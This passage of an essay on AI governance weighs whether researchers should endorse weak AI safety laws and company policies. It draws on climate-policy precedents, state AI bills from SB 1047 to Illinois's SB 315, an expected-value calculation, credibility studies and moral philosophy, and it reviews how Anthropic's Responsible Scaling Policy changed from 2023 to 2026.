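Michael Pahle and colleagues described the opposite process in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018). They asked how an early climate policy can remove the obstacles to a stricter one, such as high costs, opposition from interest groups, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will do nothing. Germany, for example, guaranteed good prices for renewable electricity, which helped make solar panels cheaper and created companies that wanted more climate policy. In California, an established air-quality regulator already had the staff and expertise to run climate programmes when the state adopted them.

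AI laws could work in similar ways. An agency that receives incident reports learns which failures are common, and can bring the legislature evidence instead of predictions. A company that already has a team to write its safety framework will spend less to comply with an audit rule, and may object less. Auditing firms that gain business from a first law have a reason to support a second one.

Whether a weak measure blocks or prepares a stronger one depends on which groups it makes more powerful. For example, an early law that lets companies choose their own auditors may create a group of lenient auditors who lobby to keep that rule.

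The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of a weak measure leading to a stronger one. In September 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. The original text would only have halved the production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists soon calculated that chlorine in the upper atmosphere would keep rising even with full compliance, so the protocol was a weak measure by the definition used here. Governments strengthened it in London in 1990, agreeing to phase out CFCs by 2000, and again in Copenhagen in 1992, moving the deadline for rich countries up to 1996.

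The treaty's design helped. It required governments to reassess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, with advice from panels of scientists and other experts. Governments could tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered without needing every national parliament to ratify the change. Restrictions on trade with non-members gave countries a reason to join.

But events outside the treaty also helped. Soon after the signing, scientists established that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced it would stop making them. DuPont was also developing substitutes to sell. Governments might well have adopted strict controls by 1992 even if the 1987 talks had failed. The protocol probably let them do it faster, because its meetings, scientific panels and procedure for tightening the limits were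 already in place.

People who warn against holding out for a stronger measure often cite the Waxman–Markey bill, an American climate bill of 2009. It would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits, with the aim of cutting emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist and one of the first to warn Congress about global warming, opposed it as too weak. He wanted a rising fee on carbon, with the money returned to the public. The House passed the bill 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it, and Congress has not passed a national cap on emissions since. Its main climate law of the following years, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, relied mostly on subsidies.

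Anyone who rejected Waxman–Markey in the hope of a stronger cap within a few years was wrong. But Hansen's opposition probably didn't help to kill the bill, which lacked votes in the Senate mainly because many senators thought it too costly. An eminent scientist's complaint that it was too weak is unlikely to have changed their minds. Most supporters of climate policy still see the bill's failure as a loss, but it had some benefits for them. The bill would have suspended state cap-and-trade programmes from 2012 to 2017 and taken away some of the Environmental Protection Agency's powers over greenhouse gases. Its failure left California free to start its own carbon market, which held its first auction in 2012.

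### From SB 1047 to SB 315

American states have now produced a short sequence of frontier AI laws, which both sides of the argument can use.

| Bill | What happened to it | Some of its main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| California's SB 53 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
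| New York's RAISE Act | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, on condition of amendments | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 | Yearly independent audits from 2028, as well as duties similar to California's |

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered models according to their cost and size, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. Part of his argument was about crowding out, since he wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security about a fast-moving technology. He did not reject regulation as such, and said that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Most large AI companies and several members of Congress had lobbied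 against the bill, so he may have had reasons for the veto that he left out of the message.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirement for a written safety plan but dropped the duties that would have let the state judge whether a release was safe. It followed the recommendations of Newsom's expert group, which put transparency first. SB 1047 and its veto helped prepare for SB 53 by leaving behind draft language, a coalition of supporters and a governor who had promised to do something. A strong bill that fails can also help later laws pass, and people may give weak laws some credit that belongs to the campaigns for stronger ones.

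In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than California's SB 53. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it, Hochul obtained an agreement to replace much of the text with language close to California's. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's and added an AI office within the state's financial regulator.

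Here SB 53 seems to have limited how strong New York's law could be. A governor under pressure from the industry could point to a larger state's law and ask why New York needed a different one. Without that model she might have signed the stronger text, or she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had done. President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws that month, which gave her another reason to stay close to California's law.

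Illinois then went further than either state. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Supporters of stepping stones can reasonably cite this as evidence, because two large states had shown that companies could operate under published frameworks, and Illinois could add a check on whether developers followed theirs. Yet SB 1047 had included annual audits two years earlier, so by mid-2026 one state had enacted one of the duties that California lost in the veto.

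Other changes between 2024 and 2026 could explain the Illinois law without SB 53. AI models became far more capable, and the public became more worried about them. In June 2026 the federal government's intervention against Anthropic's Fable 5 made the danger from frontier models front-page news. Illinois also has a different legislature and governor from California, and fewer AI companies to offend. If no other state had acted, Illinois might still have required audits in 2026, or even sooner.

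A sequence of four bills can't separate these explanations, but it does show that a weak law doesn't always block a stronger one, since a stronger law passed elsewhere after the modest laws in California and New York. It also shows that each law didn't simply build on the last, because New York's became weaker when it moved towards California's. Whether California itself adds audits would be a clearer test, because its legislature directly faces the pressure to treat the issue as settled and the companies' argument that SB 53 is enough, while Illinois faced these only indirectly.

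### Signs to look for in the text

Some features of a bill's text and history give at least a rough idea of its effect on later rules, even when a researcher has only a week to respond and cannot run an experiment.

- A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a fixed date. It is helpful when it applies to an override of state laws, because states regain their powers unless Congress acts again. It is a bad sign when it applies to the safety duties themselves, because companies can then simply wait.
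- An override of other laws is the clearest warning. Its breadth matters a great deal. SB 53 overrides some local rules within California, but only those on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and few cities were likely to write any. Waxman–Markey would have suspended a whole type of state climate programme. The federal AI bills of 2026 would override state laws to differing degrees.
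- A new enforcer can gather evidence and argue for stronger rules, provided that it has staff, money and the right to demand information. An office with two employees that receives reports and files them is unlikely to do much of this, and its existence may persuade legislators that somebody is in charge.
- A review date brings the subject back without a new campaign. It works best when someone independent must report on the results, as the Montreal Protocol's expert panels did. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, which keeps its coverage under review but not the strength of its duties.
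- Who asked for the measure is informative, especially if the same companies had just fought a stronger one. But companies can have other motives. DuPont came to support international limits on CFCs, which would apply to its competitors as well, and the limits became stricter. It helps to ask what the sponsors would lose if a tougher rule followed.

An override of state law should count for more than a review date or a new office, because the override takes effect as soon as the law does, while later politicians may waste the opportunity that a review or an office creates. If a bill combines a broad, permanent override with a promising new agency, the researcher should assume that the states will lose their powers and treat the agency's future help as uncertain.

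## Deciding whether to lend your name: a worked calculation and its moral limits

A researcher who has estimated what a weak measure does, and how it affects a stronger one, still has to decide whether to endorse the weak measure. A short calculation can combine these estimates. It is only an illustration, since nobody knows the inputs to within several percentage points, but it helps show which inputs matter most.

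### A simple rule

Let *S* be the value of the strong measure and *w* the value of the weak one, on a scale where having neither is worth zero. Let *s*₁ be the chance of later getting the strong measure if the weak one passes, and *s*₀ the chance if it doesn't. If the strong measure arrives, it replaces the weak one. The net worth of the weak measure is then

*D* = *s*₁·*S* + (1 − *s*₁)·*w* − *s*₀·*S*

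The first two terms give the expected value if the weak measure passes, covering the cases where the strong measure follows and where it doesn't. The last term is the expected value of going without the weak measure and hoping for the strong one.

Suppose the strong measure is worth *S* = 100, the weak one is worth *w* = 15, and the strong one has a 30% chance of passing if the weak one doesn't (*s*₀ = 0.30). If passing the weak measure lowers that chance to 20%, the net gain is *D* = 20 + 12 − 30 = +2, and the weak measure is slightly worth having. If the chance falls to 10%, *D* = 10 + 13.5 − 30 = −6.5. The break-even point is near 18%, so the weak measure can lower the strong one's chance by about 12 percentage points before it does more harm than good. Two researchers can therefore agree on what a bill does but disagree about whether it is worth having, because the evidence on crowding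 out is too rough to establish whether the chance would fall to 10% or 20%. Someone who finds both figures equally likely can use the average, 15%, which gives *D* = −2.25.

The starting chance *s*₀ matters just as much. If the strong measure had only a 10% chance, waiting for it would be worth 10, which is less than the 15 from the weak measure. The weak measure would then be worth having even if it eliminated any chance of the strong one. So the argument for holding out depends on being fairly optimistic about politics, and a researcher who believes legislators will almost never pass an adequate law has little reason to reject a useful weak measure for the sake of a strong one.

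An endorsement doesn't decide whether the measure passes. It raises the chance by some amount *a*, and it may cost the researcher some credibility, *c*, measured on the same scale. She should endorse when

*a*·*D* > *c*

With *D* = 2 and an endorsement that adds 5 percentage points to the chance of adoption, the gain is 0.1. To estimate *c*, she can ask how much less people would listen to her when the strong measure comes up. Suppose her support would add one percentage point to that measure's chance of adoption, which is worth about 1. If endorsing the weak measure reduces that influence by a fifth, *c* is 0.2, twice the gain, and she should decline even though she would be glad to see the weak measure pass.

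A negative *D* is a reason not to endorse, but it doesn't always justify public opposition. If *D* is −6.5 and speaking out would cut the chance of adoption by 5 percentage points, the gain is about 0.3, and she should speak out only if she would lose less than that in later influence.

### When the measure will pass anyway

No researcher could have stopped the White House Accord once the president and six companies had agreed to it. In such a case, *a* is close to zero, so *a*·*D* is too, however good or bad the measure is. But the researcher's comments on the measure can still change *s*₁.

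Once the weak measure is in place, each percentage point of *s*₁ is worth (*S* − *w*)/100, or 0.85 with the numbers above. If she calls the measure adequate and this lowers *s*₁ from 0.20 to 0.18, the loss is 1.7. That is 17 times the gain from her endorsement in the earlier example, where it helped the measure pass. If she welcomes the measure but explains why a law is still necessary, and this raises *s*₁ by half a point, she gains about 0.4. One person's remark will seldom move a legislature even that far, but the comparison would be the same if all the effects were ten times smaller.

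Sponsors usually ask experts whether a measure is better than nothing. When the measure is certain to pass, the answer has little bearing on whether an expert should endorse it. A sponsor who still collects expert names probably wants them for later, perhaps to tell the next legislature that the experts are satisfied.

### How time changes the answer

So far the calculation has assumed that both measures start immediately. Suppose instead that the weak measure can start now, but the strong one will take at least four years to pass. Suppose also that their benefits arrive evenly over ten years, at 10 a year for the strong measure and 1.5 a year for the weak one. Waiting for the strong measure is then worth 0.30 × 60 = 18. The weak measure brings 6 in the first four years, and the remaining six years bring 60 if the strong one replaces it or 9 if not. With *s*₁ at 0.10, the expected total is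 6 + 6 + 8.1 = 20.1. *D* is therefore +2.1, compared with −6.5 in the simple version.

This effect is stronger when danger is near. If only the next five years count, the strong measure would be in force for one of them, and waiting for it is worth 3. The weak measure is worth 7.5 over the same period, even if the strong one never follows.

The calculation assumes that the weak measure reduces the danger in question. A published safety framework might reduce everyday misuse but do nothing to stop a company from losing control of a model. For a researcher whose main worry is loss of control, *w* is zero and the formula becomes *D* = (*s*₁ − *s*₀)·*S*. Such a measure is harmful if it crowds out a stronger one at all, and is worth having only as a stepping stone.

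Any stronger laws that follow a weak one will also take time. The audits in the Illinois law do not begin until 2028, so someone who expects the worst danger before 2029 should not give a weak law much credit for the laws that might follow it.

### Whose advice carries information

How much an endorsement changes depends partly on what people expected the expert to say. In a 1985 article in the *Journal of Politics*, Randall Calvert modelled a rational decision maker who has to rely on imperfect advice, and showed that such a person can have good reason to listen to biased advisers. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explains why. An adviser who recommends the opposite of what people expect from her bias warns the decision maker of a problem in a way that a neutral adviser can't.

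A small model in *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) lets us put numbers on the effect of an endorsement. Suppose a legislator thinks a safety bill has an even chance of being worth passing, and asks a known supporter of regulation. If the bill is good, she always recommends it. If it is bad, she has a 30% chance of discovering this and advising against it, and otherwise she recommends it. Her recommendation raises the legislator's estimate only from 50% to about 59%, because she would probably have recommended the bill even if it were bad. Her rejection lowers the estimate to zero, since in the model she never rejects a good bill.

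Real advisers' views are harder to infer. A supporter of regulation may reject a decent bill to bargain for a better one, and a legislator who suspects this will discount what she says. If she rejects every bill, people stop seeing her as inclined to say yes. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, extended Calvert's model and found that a policy maker who favours a project ignores the objections of an adviser who is strongly biased against it. But an adviser's approval is worth more when she leans more strongly against the project.

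The most useful name on a weak bill may be that of its most demanding critic, because people who fear that the bill is too weak learn much more from her praise than from a lobbyist's. Her endorsement can therefore do more than most to get the bill passed, but also more to persuade people that they need nothing stronger. If she rejects the bill, companies that want no law at all can quote her without her reasons. She can make this harder by putting her reason in the same sentence, for example, "I oppose this bill because it would stop states from requiring audits."

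An employee who criticises her company is also saying something unexpected, since her salary and colleagues give her reasons to keep quiet. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) cites a well-established finding that people can trust a speaker more when they believe she is acting against her own interest. Outsiders learn much less from an employee's praise for her company's safety policy. Her criticism is somewhat less persuasive if listeners learn that the company has just refused her a promotion, or if they know her mainly as a critic.

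Audiences don't always work through this reasoning. Montanari and Nunnari had 201 Americans guess the colour of a ball after consulting one of two experts with opposite biases. When the expert biased against the more likely colour was the more reliable one, participants chose that expert about 76% of the time. They did so even when the starting odds were so uneven that the less reliable expert would have been more useful. A reputation for being right seems to matter a great deal, so it is important to know how an endorsement affects it.

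### What taking a position costs

In 2014 a team led by John Kotcher at George Mason University tested the common fear that scientists lose credibility by supporting policies. More than 1,200 American adults read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of several versions of a Facebook post by him. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, written by a member of the team, describes the results, published in a journal in 2017. Readers found Wilson about as credible when he called for action on climate change, or for lower emissions from coal plants, as when he only described new evidence. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

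Beall, Kotcher and colleagues then gave 2,453 Americans newspaper articles by the same fictional scientist on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. When he proposed a law requiring annual flu shots, his credibility was 0.38 points lower, on an eight-point scale, than when he only described the dangers of flu. His credibility was 0.26 points higher when he proposed a controversial law on severe weather, and 0.29 points higher when he made a mild proposal on climate change. In both experiments, how much credibility the scientist lost depended on what he supported, and often he lost none.

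Endorsing a politician does much more damage to the endorser's credibility. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, surveyed 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president the year before, and the other half read about the journal's new design. Among Donald Trump's supporters, news of the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature* as an informed source by 0.85 standard deviations, and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. The survey then offered articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. About 23% of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37% of those who hadn't. The news raised Biden supporters' trust in the journal only slightly, and it hardly changed anyone's view of either candidate.

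Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement also trusted American scientists in general a little less. In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) confirmed the loss of trust in the journal but found weaker evidence of a loss of trust in other scientists.

Unexpected advice may not always be the most persuasive, because it can make people trust the adviser less. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who were sure it had happened. The surprise changed their view of the journal but not of the candidates. A safety researcher who unexpectedly praises a weak bill may convince people that the bill is good, or that a company has won her over.

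AI safety rules are popular with American voters, so supporting one probably does little harm to a researcher's public standing, unless the rule becomes attached to one party. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes a concern besides public trust, which is that other scientists may come to doubt an advocate's objectivity. None of the experiments measured what happens to an expert who vouches for a measure that later fails. For an AI researcher, that effect could easily be the largest part of *c*, and she has to guess at it.

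### What the calculation leaves out

The rule counts only results. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973) that a person may have good reason not to decide this way. In one example, George, a young chemist with small children to support, needs work. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, would tell him to accept.

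Williams thought that answer was wrong. On the utilitarian view, George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. Williams replied that each of us is especially responsible for our own actions. People build their lives around certain commitments, and it is absurd to expect George to drop his whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce the most good overall. Williams called this demand an attack on George's "integrity".

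AI researchers often hear the argument George heard, that if they don't join the advisory board or help write the pledge, somebody less careful will. Williams gives them grounds for refusing even if that is true, provided the refusal comes from a conviction they have lived by. He allowed exceptions, though. In his second example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim kills one. Williams supposed the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it. When refusing would clearly lead to many deaths, integrity may not be enough to justify it.

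In *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006) tries to identify the agreements that nobody should make. He calls a compromise rotten if it sets up or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation, by which he means treating people as less than human. His main example is the acceptance of slavery in the United States Constitution. He allows a rotten compromise only when it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. The Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, was rotten instead because they made it with Hitler.

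Hardly any AI safety measure comes close to what Margalit calls a rotten compromise. Supporting a law that only makes companies publish their safety plans may be a mistake, but it is not a betrayal. Margalit's treatment of delay is more useful here. Some framers of the US Constitution may have believed that the union would help to end slavery. He argues that this hope could excuse their compromise only if slavery was likely to end within a generation, because it is wrong to sacrifice people now living for those who come later. A researcher who defends a weak AI measure as a first step can set a similar limit by naming the year by which the second step should happen. If she expects great danger within five years, she can't defend the measure on the grounds that it will lead to a stronger one in ten.

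Many researchers worry less about a terrible bargain than about helping, in a small way, with something they think is wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that complicity comes in degrees and can sometimes be right on balance. As *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarises it, their scheme separates people who contribute to a harm from those who have no causal part in it but still look bad. A researcher who drafts a clause that blocks state laws may contribute to the harm, while one who praises the bill after Congress passes it may contribute nothing to its passage, though she still endorses it.

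*Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (2011) describes how the people who had carried out the 1994 genocide ran refugee camps in and around Rwanda and used the refugees as human shields. Aid agencies that fed and treated the refugees therefore also helped the killers keep control. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew at the end of 1994. Other sections stayed into 1995, arguing that the refugees still needed care and that by staying they might improve conditions from within.

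The sections that stayed could point to the patients they treated. The French section could reply that treating them also strengthened the people who held them captive. Because other agencies remained after it left, the refugees still had some medical care, but the camps' leaders also still had aid to exploit. A single researcher who leaves an advisory board is often in the same position. Her departure does little harm and, unless others follow, puts little pressure on the company.

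Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, object that the people who might die in an AI catastrophe gain nothing from a researcher's moral purity. If her refusal makes a catastrophe more likely, she is putting her self-image ahead of their lives. Williams called this the charge of "self-indulgent squeamishness" and replied that it begs the question. Consequentialists treat her reluctance as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's interests, but she is reluctant because she believes the act is wrong. His reply is fair, but she still has to say why endorsing the measure is wrong, and "I would feel compromised" is a weak reason when the measure would save lives.

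A more careful consequentialist can also include some of these concerns in *c*. A well-known researcher who compromises may encourage others to compromise where it does more harm. Williams distrusted appeals to such distant effects, because people tend to make them on thin evidence to reach the respectable answer. But he accepted that the effects can be real when the act is public and the person has standing. Both conditions hold when a prominent scientist signs a statement, though they hardly did for George.

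The two sides have little to disagree about if the researcher never calls a measure adequate when she believes it isn't. Calling it adequate anyway would be her own act, whatever anyone else does, so Williams's objection applies directly. It would also reduce the trust that gives her endorsement any effect, which should matter to a consequentialist. The rule restricts her little, since she can support a measure while saying that it is not enough. She can then use the calculation to choose among the honest answers.

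### Checking one's own stake

George knew he needed the salary, but a researcher's own interests can be harder to notice because they may influence her estimates. With the numbers above, *D* is negative if *s*₁ is 0.17 and positive if it is 0.19. Nobody can tell by introspection whether her job has shifted a guess by two percentage points.

An employee whose shares would lose value under a strict law has a motive to believe that such a law is hopeless and that the company's own policy does a lot of good. Interests can also push people towards refusal, since a campaigner whose donors want a hard line has a motive to find every compromise dangerous. Some people have claimed that funding ties kept researchers from signing open letters about AI. Friendships may influence a researcher's judgment more than money does, especially in a field so small that her colleagues, housemates and former students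 work for the companies and groups she is judging.

She can write down her estimates of *w*, *s*₀ and *s*₁ before she talks to the sponsor, and ask someone with the opposite stake to do the same. She can also ask whether she would sign the same text if a rival company had written it. It helps to work out roughly how much salary, equity and grant money, and which friendships, she would lose with each answer. If she would lose a year's pay with one answer and nothing with the other, she should give more weight to the estimate of someone who would lose nothing either way.

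When she does speak, she should disclose her stake. Beall and colleagues found that a scientist's credibility depended partly on the motives readers saw in him, above all on whether they thought he wanted to serve the public. If an employee mentions her shares, her praise for her company's policy will persuade fewer people, but her criticism of it will probably persuade more.

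## Checking both sides' predictions: company safety policies, 2023 to 2026

In autumn 2023, AI safety researchers had to decide whether to support the first company safety policies. Several published their reasons and predicted how companies and governments would respond. Enough has happened since to check most of these predictions.

### How a company safety policy works

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It credited the underlying framework to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that such a policy ties safeguards to capabilities and states when the developer would have to stop until its protections improve.

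Anthropic's policy dealt with catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by an AI model. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe; a chess program, for example | No special safeguards |
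| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be of much use; Anthropic put its model Claude 2 here | Common precautions of the time, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and run without human help | Security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the model, and no release until expert testers fail to get seriously dangerous help from it |
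| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | A definition of ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model |

To find out when a model was approaching the next level, Anthropic promised to test it every three months and whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. The company aimed to trigger the warning about a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still not be dangerous.

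Anthropic promised to pause training if a model triggered the warning before the next level's safeguards were ready. It would then check whether the test had been too cautious. If it hadn't, training would resume only once the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its own limits, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and a footnote said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. But the board of directors could rewrite any of these rules after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors.

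### What each side said in 2023

The best-known supporters did not think the policies were enough, and METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) estimated that a very good policy could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. Christiano granted that this might still leave a 1% chance of extinction, which people could reasonably refuse to call "responsible". His main prediction was that the policies would make effective regulation more likely by giving governments existing practices to build on. He said he was no expert on this, and would have had significant reservations if he had expected the policies to make effective regulation less likely.

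Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, would have preferred a worldwide pause on more powerful AI, but saw little chance of one. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he argued that people who thought the danger remote could still agree to stop if certain warning signs appeared, and that a broad consensus on such conditional pauses would make good regulation easier to pass. He conceded that governments might treat company policies as sufficient or copy them into law. He thought this risk fairly low because strong public support for regulation would make the policies a minimum. Without that support, an industry standard that included conditional pauses would still be a major gain.

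The most detailed forecast came from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023). Companies would promise to stop at certain capabilities, and governments would turn those promises into hard regulation. By the time models might be able to take control from humans, researchers would understand their inner workings well enough to check them, and governments would require the check. He expected companies to agree because the strictest conditions applied only to future models, and people give up future profits more easily than present ones. Once 80% of companies had accepted a standard, governments would find it easy to deal with the other 20%. He called this only one way things could go well, and was very worried that it could fail at any step.

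Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, compared the policies with the rules for nuclear power in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (Campos, 2023). American regulators require that a reactor's core be damaged no more than about once in 10,000 years. Anthropic had called some dangers "unlikely" without giving a number, so a reader couldn't tell whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. In *Responsible Scaling*, a review of Anthropic's policy, the think tank IAPS also asked for risk thresholds that outsiders could verify.

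Campos also objected to what he called the white knight clause, which lets a company race ahead because it thinks its rivals are worse. He pointed out that every company thinks of itself as one of the good ones. He doubted that companies would carry out ambitious policies unless governments forced them to. He expected them to say that pausing was unrealistic and would hurt innovation or their country's position in the race, and to promote a weak version to policymakers who couldn't tell the difference. But he agreed that companies should have to meet stated requirements before continuing, and he would have welcomed an extremely ambitious version in law. He acknowledged that Anthropic's white knight clause was weaker than the one ARC Evals had proposed.

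The campaign group Control AI wanted governments to cap the computation used to train AI systems. Its main objection to company safety policies, in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), was that they let development continue until someone showed that a model was dangerous, instead of requiring the developer to show that it was safe. Miotti and Wasil gave the policies little credit, though they accepted that governments might have to build the institutions for a cap before imposing one. They also warned that a company could abandon its policy whenever it judged a competitor too risky, but the 2023 exception covered only extreme emergencies. Their complaint that a company needn't say whether it would pause didn't fit Anthropic's policy either.

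Several of these writers had interests at stake. Hubinger disclosed his job, and Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Campos was helping to write the kind of standards he recommended as an alternative.

One supporter replied to Campos that they both found the policies insufficient, and that the question was whether adopting them would make it easier or harder to pass stronger rules later. The supporter expected AI's growing economic importance to give governments many more chances to act. Campos thought there might be too little time to revise a bad framework.

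### Copied by companies, then by legislators

The policies spread quickly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, and by early 2026 eleven companies had followed Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. When only Anthropic had a policy, Hubinger had hoped other companies would follow. But coverage was weaker outside the United States. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was still urging four of the nine companies it graded, three Chinese companies and France's Mistral, to publish a full framework.

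Legislators also used the policies as a model. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for written safety frameworks. Williams and Freund describe the company policies as a foundation for these rules. Christiano's prediction was right to that extent, although legislators might have asked for written frameworks anyway.

Hubinger had predicted more than paperwork, but none of the American state laws sets a level of capability at which a company must stop training. The EU code comes closer, since developers who sign it agree to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable, but they largely choose the criteria themselves. The state laws fit Karnofsky's worry fairly well: that governments would copy the policies into law without demanding much more. Campos had feared that legislators would be persuaded to accept a version without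 any real trade-off between safety and progress. A law that makes companies publish a plan, with no check on whether the plan is good enough, is close to that.

### How Anthropic's promise weakened

Anthropic changed its policy several times before it removed the promise to pause. In October 2024 it began testing at intervals of up to six months instead of three, because the shorter deadline had left too little time for thorough tests. It also stopped requiring the sixfold safety margin, saying that the science of testing was too immature to set one precisely. The same version broadened the exception for rivals, allowing Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Miotti and Wasil had been wrong about the original text, but the new exception was much closer to what they had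 warned about.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below, because capabilities did not fall into neat levels. In May 2025 it began applying its ASL-3 safeguards and narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that would-be bioweapon makers were more likely to get past a model's refusals than to steal the model. Anthropic also made the policy stricter in some ways, adding thresholds for models that can speed up AI research and requiring reports on what its models could do and how well its safeguards worked.

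Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on February 24, 2026, removed the unilateral commitment to pause. The policy explains the change mainly as a collective action problem: if one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who put it more bluntly, telling *TIME* that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

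Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But passing those tests did not prove that the models were dangerous, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. The federal government had moved slowly on AI safety, and no company could provide some of the protections that future models might need on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the highest standard of security for model weights was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

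Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 so loosely that any company could comply, but said this would have gone against the policy's purpose. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that a strict promise can make a company's reports less honest. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means very costly safeguards or even a pause, the company has a reason not to declare it.

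Version 3.0 kept the ASL-3 protections. It added a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months that explains why the company thinks it should go ahead. Outsiders have used the reports, and METR published a critical review of part of one in October 2026.

Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor close to such a model has good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. The second promise is easy to escape because a single careless or secretive competitor cancels it.

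### Was it a broken promise?

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought so, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In November 2026 the organisers of the MisAnthropic Statement, an open letter against the company, were still citing the change.

These critics can point to Anthropic's own descriptions of its policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government in 2023, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

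In Anthropic's defence, the 2025 text also contained the broader exception for rivals, so a careful reader could see that the promise was conditional. Williams and Freund accept this, but say that Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the promise was firmer than it was. They disliked the new version at first but later warmed to it. They think openly dropping a promise is better than leaving in place one that the company will not follow.

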